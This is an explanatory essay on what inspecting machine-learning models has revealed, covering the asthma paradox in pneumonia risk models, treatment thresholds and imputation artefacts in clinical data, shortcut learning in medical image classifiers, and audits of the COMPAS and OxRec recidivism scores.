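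Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and has 46 inputs from medical histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 46 single curves and 10 pairs, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs for nearly 300,000 patients. The AUCs were:

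| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate of the five models on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

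This model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that, after adjusting for the other inputs, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

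Other oddities are harder to interpret. The risk jumps at age 67, perhaps because retirees have different health insurance. It jumps again at 86, where doctors may treat patients differently, or the error bars may be too wide to tell whether the jump is real. The risk falls above age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting, because very few patients were over 95. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) suggested instead that doctors might treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100. Both explanations fit the curve, so inspecting it isn't enough to tell which is right.

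### What exactly did the inspection detect?

The model had correctly learned that asthma patients in these hospitals died less often. Because the test patients had received the same kind of care, using this pattern would, if anything, improve the test score. Testing the model at another hospital would not have exposed the problem either if doctors there also treated asthma patients promptly.

Suppose that 8 in 100 asthma patients with pneumonia die when they get intensive care at once, and that 20 in 100 would die if sent home. The records would show only the 8% death rate. A model trained on them could accurately predict deaths under the usual treatment, but it would be dangerous to use that prediction to decide whom to send home. Of the flaws defined earlier, this is closest to label bias, because deaths after treatment stand in for deaths without it. Reading the model revealed the association,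 but doctors had to explain it. The association was a flaw only because the score was meant to guide the decision about whom to send home. A hospital could keep the asthma term if it wanted to forecast how many intensive care patients would die.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show that a term with the "wrong" sign need not mean a faulty model. They built a simulation in which age increased the risk of kidney disease and trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. On new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its risk estimates were accurate, yet SHAP showed that greater age lowered the predicted risk. This happened because age and kidney disease each made people more likely to be in hospital. Young patients in hospital often had kidney disease, whereas older ones had many other reasons to be there. The model was therefore correct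 about hospital patients but would be wrong about the general population. Carriero and colleagues stress that this applies equally to readable models.

The same caution applies to *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty* (2026), which used explainable boosting machines to look for the best age for a knee replacement in records of patients who had had the operation. If surgeons operate only on the fittest 85-year-olds, a low risk at 85 describes that group and may not apply to less healthy people of the same age.

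Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model to decide who gets treated can harm patients while the model's AUC stays the same or rises. They describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. This excludes patients with fast-growing tumours, who die sooner but whose tumours respond best to radiotherapy. If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, by contrast, more of them would have died despite their low scores, and the AUC would probably have fallen.

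In an invented example of this effect, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without. When everyone is treated, a model that uses only tumour growth has an AUC of about 0.60. If the hospital stops treating the fast-growing group, the AUC rises to 0.70 because more of the patients the model rated as high risk die.

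### Jumps at round numbers

Treatment also changes the shape of the risk curves for laboratory results. If the danger from a failing kidney rises smoothly but doctors start treatment only above a certain blood value, risk rises up to that value and then drops. Lengerich and colleagues simulated this with several kinds of treatment benefit. A threshold set too high produced a sudden drop in risk when applied strictly and a hump when applied more loosely.

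They then searched real curves automatically. One test replaces each step in a curve with a sloping line and compares how well the model fits the outcomes before and after. Another finds points where a rising curve starts to fall. It leaves out valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range.

In the pneumonia data, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The clearest paradoxes came from three versions of an intensive care dataset that covers about three decades at one hospital system, the largest with 76,540 hospitalisations. Healthy blood sodium is 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, and risk rose on either side of that range. But above 150 it began to fall, and patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145. In the newest version, risk peaked at moderately raised levels of creatinine (3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre), a sign of poor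 kidney function, and dropped sharply at higher levels.

This dataset also records treatments, so Lengerich and colleagues could check their explanation. Fluid and electrolyte replacement increased at the sodium level where risk began to fall, and continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These treatment records are better evidence than a plausible explanation based on the curve alone, but they do not prove that treatment caused the drop in risk. People on long-term dialysis also have high creatinine without being newly ill, which may explain part of the drop. The 2022 preprint, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, attributed 8,000 excess deaths a year in the US to the creatinine paradox. The 2025 article does not repeat that figure and calls for prospective studies to establish causation.

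Jumps in risk can also disappear as medicine changes. Those at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out in the newer data, though one at 80 remained. A model trained on the older records would therefore have learned the effects of outdated care. An odd curve can thus reflect medical practice as well as a flaw in the model. If patients with severely raised creatinine do better than those with moderately raised levels, perhaps doctors should start treatment sooner.

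### Missing values that look like measurements

Medical records have many gaps, and the way people fill them can also distort a model. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examines a model's heart-rate curve for pneumonia patients. Hospitals had left out normal readings, and the dataset listed the missing rates, 91% of the total, as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125 beats per minute. The curve was sensibly flat across that range, but it added 0.22 to the risk score, as if a normal heart rate were dangerous. The contribution at zero was −0.04, so a patient with a recorded rate of 80 would get about 30% higher odds of death than an identical patient whose normal rate went unrecorded.

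No test set drawn from these records could reveal the error, because the records include no patients in the affected range. The error would matter only when a hospital that records normal heart rates used the model. Chen and colleagues suggest lowering the curve between 38 and 125 by hand to match the value at zero, which requires no retraining.

Filling in missing values with an average created a problem that editing the model cannot fix. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and healthy values are around 1,000. In an intensive care dataset, 60% of patients had no measurement, mostly because doctors could see that their oxygen was fine. These patients were assigned the average of the measured values, 323.6. The resulting risk curve has a deep, narrow dip at that value, so the model gives a low risk to a patient whose ratio really is 323 and whose lungs are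 working poorly. Overall accuracy hardly suffers, because most patients at that point on the curve are healthy. Redrawing the curve would not help, because no single risk is right for both the patients who were measured at that value and those who were assigned it. A separate code for missing values would have kept the two groups apart.

Chen and colleagues automated the search for such dips by checking whether each curve has an unusual spike at the input's average value. They found spikes in 4 of 13 inputs, including one too small to notice by eye. Two more sophisticated ways of filling the gaps, which predict each missing value from the patient's other data, also gave healthy patients P/F ratios that were much too low, but spread them over a wide range. That lowered the predicted risk for a much larger number of sick patients and left no single dip for a reader to notice.

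Even a readable model may be unable to show such an error. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), an additive model with smooth curves could not represent the sharp dip in the risk curve for the P/F ratio. Its distorted curve underestimated the risk at ratios between 300 and 600.

Staff may also fill gaps with misleading values. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes intensive care staff who cannot assess the consciousness of heavily sedated patients. They sometimes enter a score of 3, which means a deep coma, and sometimes 15, which means fully responsive. A model trained in a unit with one practice could misjudge patients in a unit with the other.

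### Should people use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models instead of explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, the user cannot tell whether the patient at hand is among the other 10%. It may also match the model's predictions while using different inputs from the model. Rudin extends the criticism to heatmaps, with an example in which those for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog look essentially the same.

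The objection about agreement applies most directly to approximations such as LIME. SHAP's contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but they still compress it into one number per input. Post hoc methods can also find flaws like the asthma pattern, as they did with the reversed effect of age in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. The stronger case for a readable model is that its terms are the actual calculation and that people can repair them. Doctors can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, although they can't determine from the data how positive it should be. Weld suggests adding an input for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient and then retraining, so that the model can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the care.

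Rudin also disputes the idea that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, while correcting the data after reading the models improved performance significantly. She also argues on theoretical grounds that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that at least one of them is probably readable. She proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. She concedes that building readable models takes expertise and can require solving hard computational problems.

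The results for pneumonia and readmission support Rudin on accuracy, but both tasks used inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age or a drug dose, whereas a single pixel means very little. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) reports that a neural network for mammograms, tested on about 4,000 women, predicted breast cancer substantially better than the standard method. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who works on the system, calls the black box problem "a myth" because many methods exist for interpreting such results. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and bases its prediction on the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train.

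Correlated inputs are a more awkward problem for Rudin's position. Chang and colleagues trained additive models on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. They trained one model with an algorithm that cycled through all the inputs, and another with an algorithm that always chose the most useful input next. The models' prediction errors differed by only 0.5%, but the second showed little or no effect of race because it could get the same information from correlated inputs. A reader could conclude from one model that race mattered in these data and from the other that it did not. Rudin's large set of equally good models is therefore a difficulty as well as a resource, because reading one of them does not reveal what the others would show. Chang and colleagues recommend the model that spreads its weight over many inputs, because people can then see a possible bias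 and investigate it.

Finding errors by reading a model also depends on someone recognising that a curve is odd. Any doctor would question the asthma term, but few people have firm expectations about the risk at a creatinine level of 6. Automatic tests can flag an odd shape but not explain it. Larger models also take more reading. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues did not examine them all. For each of three patients, they looked at the six terms that added most to the risk. This selection would miss any term that wrongly lowered a patient's risk, as the asthma term did in the pneumonia model.

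## What has inspection revealed in medical image classifiers?

Image classifiers have no curves for doctors to read, so researchers inspect them with post hoc explanations. The standard success story comes from outside medicine, where explanations showed that Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifier recognised many horse pictures by a source tag. Medical classifiers can rely on similar marks. But in the best-known medical cases, researchers suspected a shortcut before they looked at any explanation, and in two of those cases the main evidence came from ordinary statistics.

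### Pneumonia across hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the source of the hospital-token example that Geirhos and colleagues retell. The study used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

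A network trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from those two sites and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

The internal results already contained a clue, because the same network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The pooled figure is higher because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pooled scans with pneumonia but only 20% of those without, so a model can rank most pairs of scans correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

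To check whether a network would take this shortcut, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how they divided the cases between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
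| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used a shortcut, and finding it didn't require looking inside the network. It also counts against another explanation, that the hospitals labelled pneumonia differently (Mount Sinai's labels included cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility). The labels differed just as much in the balanced dataset, where the AUC barely changed in Indiana.

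Zech and colleagues drew their heatmaps for a second network, which they had trained to identify the hospital each scan came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. The heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and, in some scans, the metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. The study shows only that the pneumonia model could have used the token, but people who retell it often confuse the two networks and say that the model did. The second network could also identify the hospital without the token. The heatmap divides each scan into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH scan with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital.

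The same problem can arise within one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the stored emergency scans had black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

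### Hip fractures at a single hospital

Researchers can also expose such a model without testing it at another hospital. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, of which 3% showed a fracture. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They could also predict from the same images which scanner had taken the picture (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). A model that used only hospital records of this kind predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

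To test whether the image model detected fractures or only these circumstances, Badgeley and colleagues paired each of the 207 test scans with a fracture with one fracture-free scan. The AUC was 0.77 when they chose the partners at random and 0.76 when they matched them on age and sex. Matching on weight, pain and recent falls as well lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as scanner, department and priority lowered it to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. These last pairs differed in little that the hospital recorded except the fracture, so a model that recognised fractures should still have told them apart.

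By contrast, an Australian hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test, although there were fewer variables to match on. Gale's system first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed most of the areas where hospital-specific marks appear, and then examined the joint at high resolution.

The Mount Sinai model, by contrast, was built in a way that made this failure likely. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and condensed the network's description of it into ten numbers that preserve the largest differences between images, the largest of which was the scanner. This process could easily erase a hairline fracture, and the model had only 572 fracture scans to learn from. The result shows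 that a respectable AUC can come entirely from circumstances such as the scanner, but not that fracture detectors usually work this way.

Even where the shortcut predicts well, it can mislead a doctor. A radiologist who knows the patient has just fallen will factor that in alongside the model's score, without realising the score may already reflect it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

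### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many papers reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) re-created and audited these systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They were suspicious of the results from the start, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked. Scans of the new disease were scarce, so developers had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

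The first dataset in the audit was built this way. It combined 112,120 negative scans from the NIH with 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from published figures and websites. The networks had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out scans from the same sources but 0.76 on scans from the Valencia region of Spain, losing about half of their advantage over chance. DeGrave and colleagues then trained on the Spanish scans, expecting fewer shortcuts because all of them came from one region. The networks generalized no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish scans and 0.70 on the first dataset. The same gap appeared with simpler networks, and when a Spanish scan counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

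The researchers started looking for the shortcuts only after they saw the drop, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They used three methods.

Their heatmaps came from a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows left over from publications, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19.

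Next, the researchers generated counterfactual images by training one network to redraw negative scans to look positive and another to do the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of the disease, but they often changed the markers and borders too. The original classifiers usually switched their answers on the redrawn scans. This confirms that they used something the redrawing had changed, but it doesn't show which change mattered, because the networks had learned the differences between the two sources of images and altered several of them at once.

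The third method isolated a single feature, which the heatmaps had suggested testing. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative scan. The classifier's estimate of the probability that the negative scan showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive scan's score fell, but not by enough to change the answer. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This is the most direct evidence in the audit because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

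The audit also found a weakness in external testing. In both datasets, patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images than in the negative ones, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative scan raised its score. A classifier that relies on the patient's position could therefore keep part of its accuracy in Spain without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues had similarly warned that a network might learn to recognise the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. This shortcut would work at every hospital but fail on patients who had not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a plausible inference, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external accuracy came from shortcuts.

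According to the Allen School, these models were probably rarely or never used clinically. Janizek warned there that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, but that its problems become clear only over many images.

Some later work looks for shortcuts in the data rather than the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each respond to one kind of artefact, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive scans in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A network trained on COVIDx might still ignore both shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest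 Radiographs* (2025) also checks the data, picking out scans for people to review before training begins.

### Rulers, ink and plasters on skin

Photographs of skin lesions often contain other objects. In ISIC2019, a public collection for training melanoma detectors, colourful plasters tend to appear beside benign lesions, and rulers and ink marks beside malignant ones. Dermatologists presumably measure or mark a spot because it already looks suspicious. A classifier that relies on the ink would be copying the dermatologist's judgement and could miss a melanoma that nobody had marked.

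Researchers already knew about these objects when Pahde and colleagues used them to test Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding shortcuts in a network and then training them out. They first ran SpRAy on ordinary heatmaps from a melanoma classifier. It did not group the ruler images together, because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture. The ruler images did form a group when they ran SpRAy on relevance scores for the network's internal units, which record how much each learned pattern contributed to the prediction wherever it occurred. Clustering the units instead of the images revealed sets of units that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint, and a related method found one that responded to white hair.

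A person still has to look at each group, but the procedure reduces the labelling that follows. Starting from a few images with, say, a ruler, it learns a direction *h* in the network's activations that represents rulers, as in a concept test. It then gives every image *x* a score,

s(x) = h · a(x),

where a(x) stands for the image's activations. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, and repeat the process with a better direction. In this way Pahde and colleagues found photographs with rulers that the existing labels had missed. They did the same for pacemakers in chest X-rays, which are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. The choice of layer mattered, and directions from early layers failed to pick out the pacemakers.

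The search looks for unusual behaviour, so it may flag behaviour that is medically sound. More worryingly, it may miss a shortcut that a network uses on most images of a class, because the shortcut is then the network's normal behaviour. Pahde and colleagues had this problem with some artefacts they had inserted, and needed a different method that describes a network's typical strategies as well as its unusual ones. Their work on rulers and ink also involved no outside clinic, so it does not show how much accuracy a melanoma detector would lose on images without them.

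### Stains and scanners in cancer images

Pathologists stain tissue before they examine it, and the colours vary with the laboratory and the slide scanner. Delzer and Bender mention networks that appeared to detect cancer but had learned staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner, which happened to correlate with malignancy. These patterns work like the hospital token, but they cover the whole image.

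Evidence from 2026 on differences between sites is clearer for scans than for tissue slides. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) lists variation in staining among the obstacles to trustworthy pathology models, but the figures it gives come from prostate MRI. In a study of 5,478 examinations from 13 European centres, models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 AUC when tested on another. Such a loss could mean that a model took a shortcut, or that it learned real signs of cancer that look different on an unfamiliar machine. Telling the two apart takes a further test, such as matching or swapping.

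Some newer models perform nearly as well at other hospitals as at the ones where they were trained. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies published since 2022. A classifier that separated COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. For a commercial prostate cancer detector, the figures were 0.95 and 0.91. A network for multiple sclerosis had an external AUC of 0.836, which rose to 0.933 when its developers added computer-generated images to the training data. Six studies are too few to establish a trend, and external testing would not reveal a shortcut present at both the training and test hospitals.

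### An attention head that reads the corner text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for the part of a network that responds to writing on X-rays. They examined a transformer with 144 attention heads, which splits each image into 196 patches. Each head assigns weights that determine how much each patch contributes to its output. On a scan with text in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of that text. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%, and no other head put more than 12.4% on any patch.

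The researchers then ran the network on 200 scans from the collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images. In 123 of them (62%), the head weighted the corner more than twice as heavily as the centre of the chest. The share was 79% on NIH scans. Two other transformers each had a similar head.

To check that the text was the cause, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered it with a flat grey square, but the head put weight on the square too. They then filled the corner with realistic tissue texture instead. The head's weight on the lungs rose by about half on average in the affected scans but hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to the text.

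To test whether diagnoses depended on the head, the researchers switched it off in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. Of 200 diagnoses, 10 changed, and the rate was about the same in scans where the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). Switching off two more heads doubled the number of changes, but again they were not concentrated in the affected scans. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in so many places that removing a few heads makes no difference, and that inspection had found a danger that tests of the output cannot detect.

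The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that these classifiers do not use the text to make a diagnosis. The head was already present in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned that hospital labels predict disease. It seems to respond to sharp local contrast, which printed letters have. Further training on 200 X-rays left the head's behaviour almost unchanged, but behaviour can survive training without being useful if it does no harm. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help to settle the question. Muhumuza and Kalenzi erased the text but measured only the head's weights, so they have shown what one part of the network responds to, but not that the network relies on it.

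### How often did inspection make the discovery?

The horse tag is the clearest case here of a shortcut discovered through an explanation. External testing and the five engineered datasets revealed the pneumonia model's shortcut, and matching revealed the hip-fracture model's. In the COVID-19 audit, researchers suspected shortcuts, then found a drop in accuracy, and then examined heatmaps. Researchers already knew about the rulers and ink in skin photographs, although inspection found images that the labels had missed.

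This tally partly reflects the order in which people worked. Zech and colleagues considered heatmaps inexact and focused on other tests, so nobody knows what a careful search of their pneumonia model would have found. Inspection also helped identify why models failed, which the accuracy figures could not do. A drop from 0.992 to 0.76 doesn't show whether the cause is a marker, an arrow or the patient's shoulders, and developers need to know that before they can collect better data.

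The famous cases are also a skewed sample. When a model's performance drops sharply at a new hospital, researchers have a reason to investigate and a striking result to publish. A shortcut that works at every hospital, like the chest tube, causes no drop, so it is less likely to be investigated or become well known. Inspection would matter most for these shortcuts, but the famous cases are little evidence of how often it would find them.

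## What has inspection revealed in criminal-justice risk scores?

Courts and probation services use risk scores to estimate whether a person will reoffend. COMPAS, the best-known American score, has a secret formula, so outsiders have had to infer how it works from its outputs. Researchers still disagree about whether it depends on race. OxRec, a score used in the Netherlands, has a formula published in a scientific journal. Inspectors found definite faults in OxRec, but one had already been in the software for seven years.

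### ProPublica's error rates and the developer's reply

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). A questionnaire of 137 items, filled in from defendants' answers and their criminal records, feeds software that gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida uses the score mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of these scores through a public records request and looked up who had reoffended within two years, which in practice meant a new arrest. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and gives these results for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

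| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it was right about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, as in the last row. This argument relies on calibration, the requirement that a given score mean the same risk regardless of race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the finding of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants whom the score wrongly marks as future criminals.

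Both sides can be right about the numbers. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of those labelled higher risk who do, and t the share of reoffenders who get that label. The share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If 61% of people labelled higher-risk reoffended (v) and 65% of reoffenders got that label (t) in both groups, then with the reoffending rates in the table, 44% of black non-reoffenders would still be labelled higher-risk, against 27% of white ones. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score can't equalise v, t and the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher-risk.

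The gap in COMPAS's error rates between black and white defendants doesn't show which inputs the score uses. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, showed this with a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones, because the black defendants in Broward County were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, but Rudin and colleagues cite a simple model based on age and prior offences that matched it.

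Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders with less than two years of records in its data, but dropped the equivalent people who had not reoffended. This raised the measured overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The true figures in the last row of the table are therefore lower, while the error rates in the two rows above it hardly change. Neither side's figures can reveal label bias, because both sides count arrests as crimes.

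ProPublica also tested whether scores differed by race among otherwise similar defendants. It fitted a regression to data on 6,172 people, controlling for age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and actual reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk score. The regression was a simple attempt to reconstruct COMPAS's reasoning from its outputs, and later researchers tried to improve on it.

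### One model to copy the score, another to predict the outcome

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for auditors who have a secret model's scores but can't run the model on new cases. They train two additive models of the kind that exposed the asthma pattern, using the same people and the same inputs. The first, the mimic model, learns to reproduce the secret scores. It minimises the average of

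(S(x) − Ŝ(x))²,

where S(x) is a person's actual score and Ŝ(x) the mimic's estimate. The second, the outcome model, learns to predict who really reoffended. Each model has one curve per input, so the auditor can subtract one curve from the other. If the mimic's curve is higher at age 19, say, then the secret score treats 19-year-olds as riskier than their record of reoffending justifies. Error bars on the difference show whether it could be noise.

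Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One was a published formula for judging whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave zero to the other inputs. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said they used eight of the 16 available inputs. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

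On the Broward County data, the mimic model and the outcome model estimated very similar effects for prior offences, and for age between 20 and 70. But COMPAS appeared to treat 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, although risk in the outcome model was highest among the young. It also rated women as riskier, and men as less risky, than their actual reoffending warranted. The mimic model rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcome model did. Tan and colleagues add that the outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination, in which case the comparison would understate the bias.

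These curves are only as informative as the mimic is accurate, and this mimic copied the score poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on the 10-point scale. If scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 2.9, so the mimic accounts for only about half of the variation. A random forest, which can represent far more complicated rules, did no better. A lack of cases does not explain the poor fit either, since training on only 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1.

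The more likely reason is that COMPAS uses information that ProPublica didn't have. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this. If the data lack an input that affects both the secret score and actual reoffending, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the New York and Chicago scores, it was zero or very close to it. The successful checks on those two scores are therefore weak evidence that the method works on COMPAS.

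A missing input matters most for the finding about race. Suppose COMPAS gives points for unemployment, unemployment is more common among the black defendants, and the auditor has no employment data. The mimic will then use race as a stand-in for employment, even if race is nowhere in the formula. Tan and colleagues deliberately included race to see if the score differed by race, whether or not COMPAS used it directly. On that reading, their result describes a difference in scores between people who are alike in the recorded inputs, but it doesn't identify which part of the formula produces the difference.

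### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues object that the missing inputs could distort every curve in such a mimic. They tried to isolate one part of COMPAS instead, using the company's own guide for practitioners. The guide gives the score for violent reoffending as

−w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance,

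without the values of the weights. Consider people who have just been arrested for the first time and have the best possible answers to everything else. Their age at first arrest is their present age, and the last three terms add nothing, so the formula reduces to −(w₁ + w₂) × age. No one of the same age can score lower. If the guide is correct, a plot of everyone's score against age should therefore have a straight lower edge.

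The edge was curved, falling by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, 0.070 up to 35, 0.040 up to 48 and only 0.025 after that. (These are raw-score points, which the software later converts to the scale from 1 to 10.) The argument assumes that, at most ages, someone in the data has the best possible answers. Rudin and colleagues could check this for parts of the criminal record but not for education, work or drug use, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on those subjects. Still, the edge is smooth and has fewer than ten outliers, which would be surprising if it were just a result of who happened to be in the data.

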